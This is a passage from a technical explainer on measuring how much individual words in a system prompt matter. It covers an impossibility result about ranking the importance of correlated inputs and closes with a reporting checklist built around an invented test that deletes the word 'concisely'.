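- **Complete:** the ranking has no ties.

A complete ranking has to put either income or the debt ratio first. If it puts income first, it also does so for the model that relies more on the debt ratio, because the ranking is stable. It therefore isn't faithful to that model. The same contradiction arises if the debt ratio comes first.

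The main assumption is that the training procedure can produce two models that rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that we should expect this when correlated inputs play interchangeable roles and training involves chance. The result doesn't apply if the inputs are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the procedure has a built-in bias toward one input. Another option is to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which gives interchangeable inputs roughly equal scores, and reporting those inputs as tied.

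The problem is common in practice. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

When someone masks the words of a system prompt, the model stays fixed, and the scores change because the queries and the random draws change. The theorem includes neither of these, so we can conclude very little from it about system prompts.

A similar argument does work for queries. If "concisely" matters more than "Python" on one query and less on another, no single ranking without ties can be right for both. But this argument assumes that the order reverses, which has to be tested with a crossed design. The argument fails for runs because, with a fixed model, query and settings, a word has one expected effect. Averaging over more runs gives a closer estimate of that effect, so variation between runs only affects how many runs are needed.

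The theorem is more relevant when a provider replaces a model, because the new version may rely on different words to produce equally good replies. The developer should then repeat the measurements instead of reusing the old scores. Allowing ties is also useful. A map should give "Python" and "suggest" the same shade if the difference between their scores could be due to chance.

### A reporting checklist

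The table lists what a report on a word's importance should contain. The example entries continue the invented test of "concisely", with word count as the score.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature 1, prompt caching off, date of the test |
| Prompt and masking rule | Full text of the prompt; "concisely" deleted with no replacement |
| Queries | 20 drawn at random from last month's users, one per conversation |
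| Runs | Three per query for each version, in random order |
| Average effect, with its sign | −60 words, standard error 10 |
| Variation between queries, after subtracting noise | Standard deviation of 31 words, 95% confidence interval 10 to 57 |
| Noise check | A second copy of the original prompt, compared with the first: +4 words on average |
| Number of words tested | One, chosen in advance |
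| Rare but serious queries | Ten extra questions about dangerous tasks, reported separately; no warnings lost when "concisely" is present |
| Test on new queries | Predicted −60 words; measured −52 on 20 new queries |
| Limits of the claim | Not tested in other languages, on later model versions or with other words deleted at the same time |
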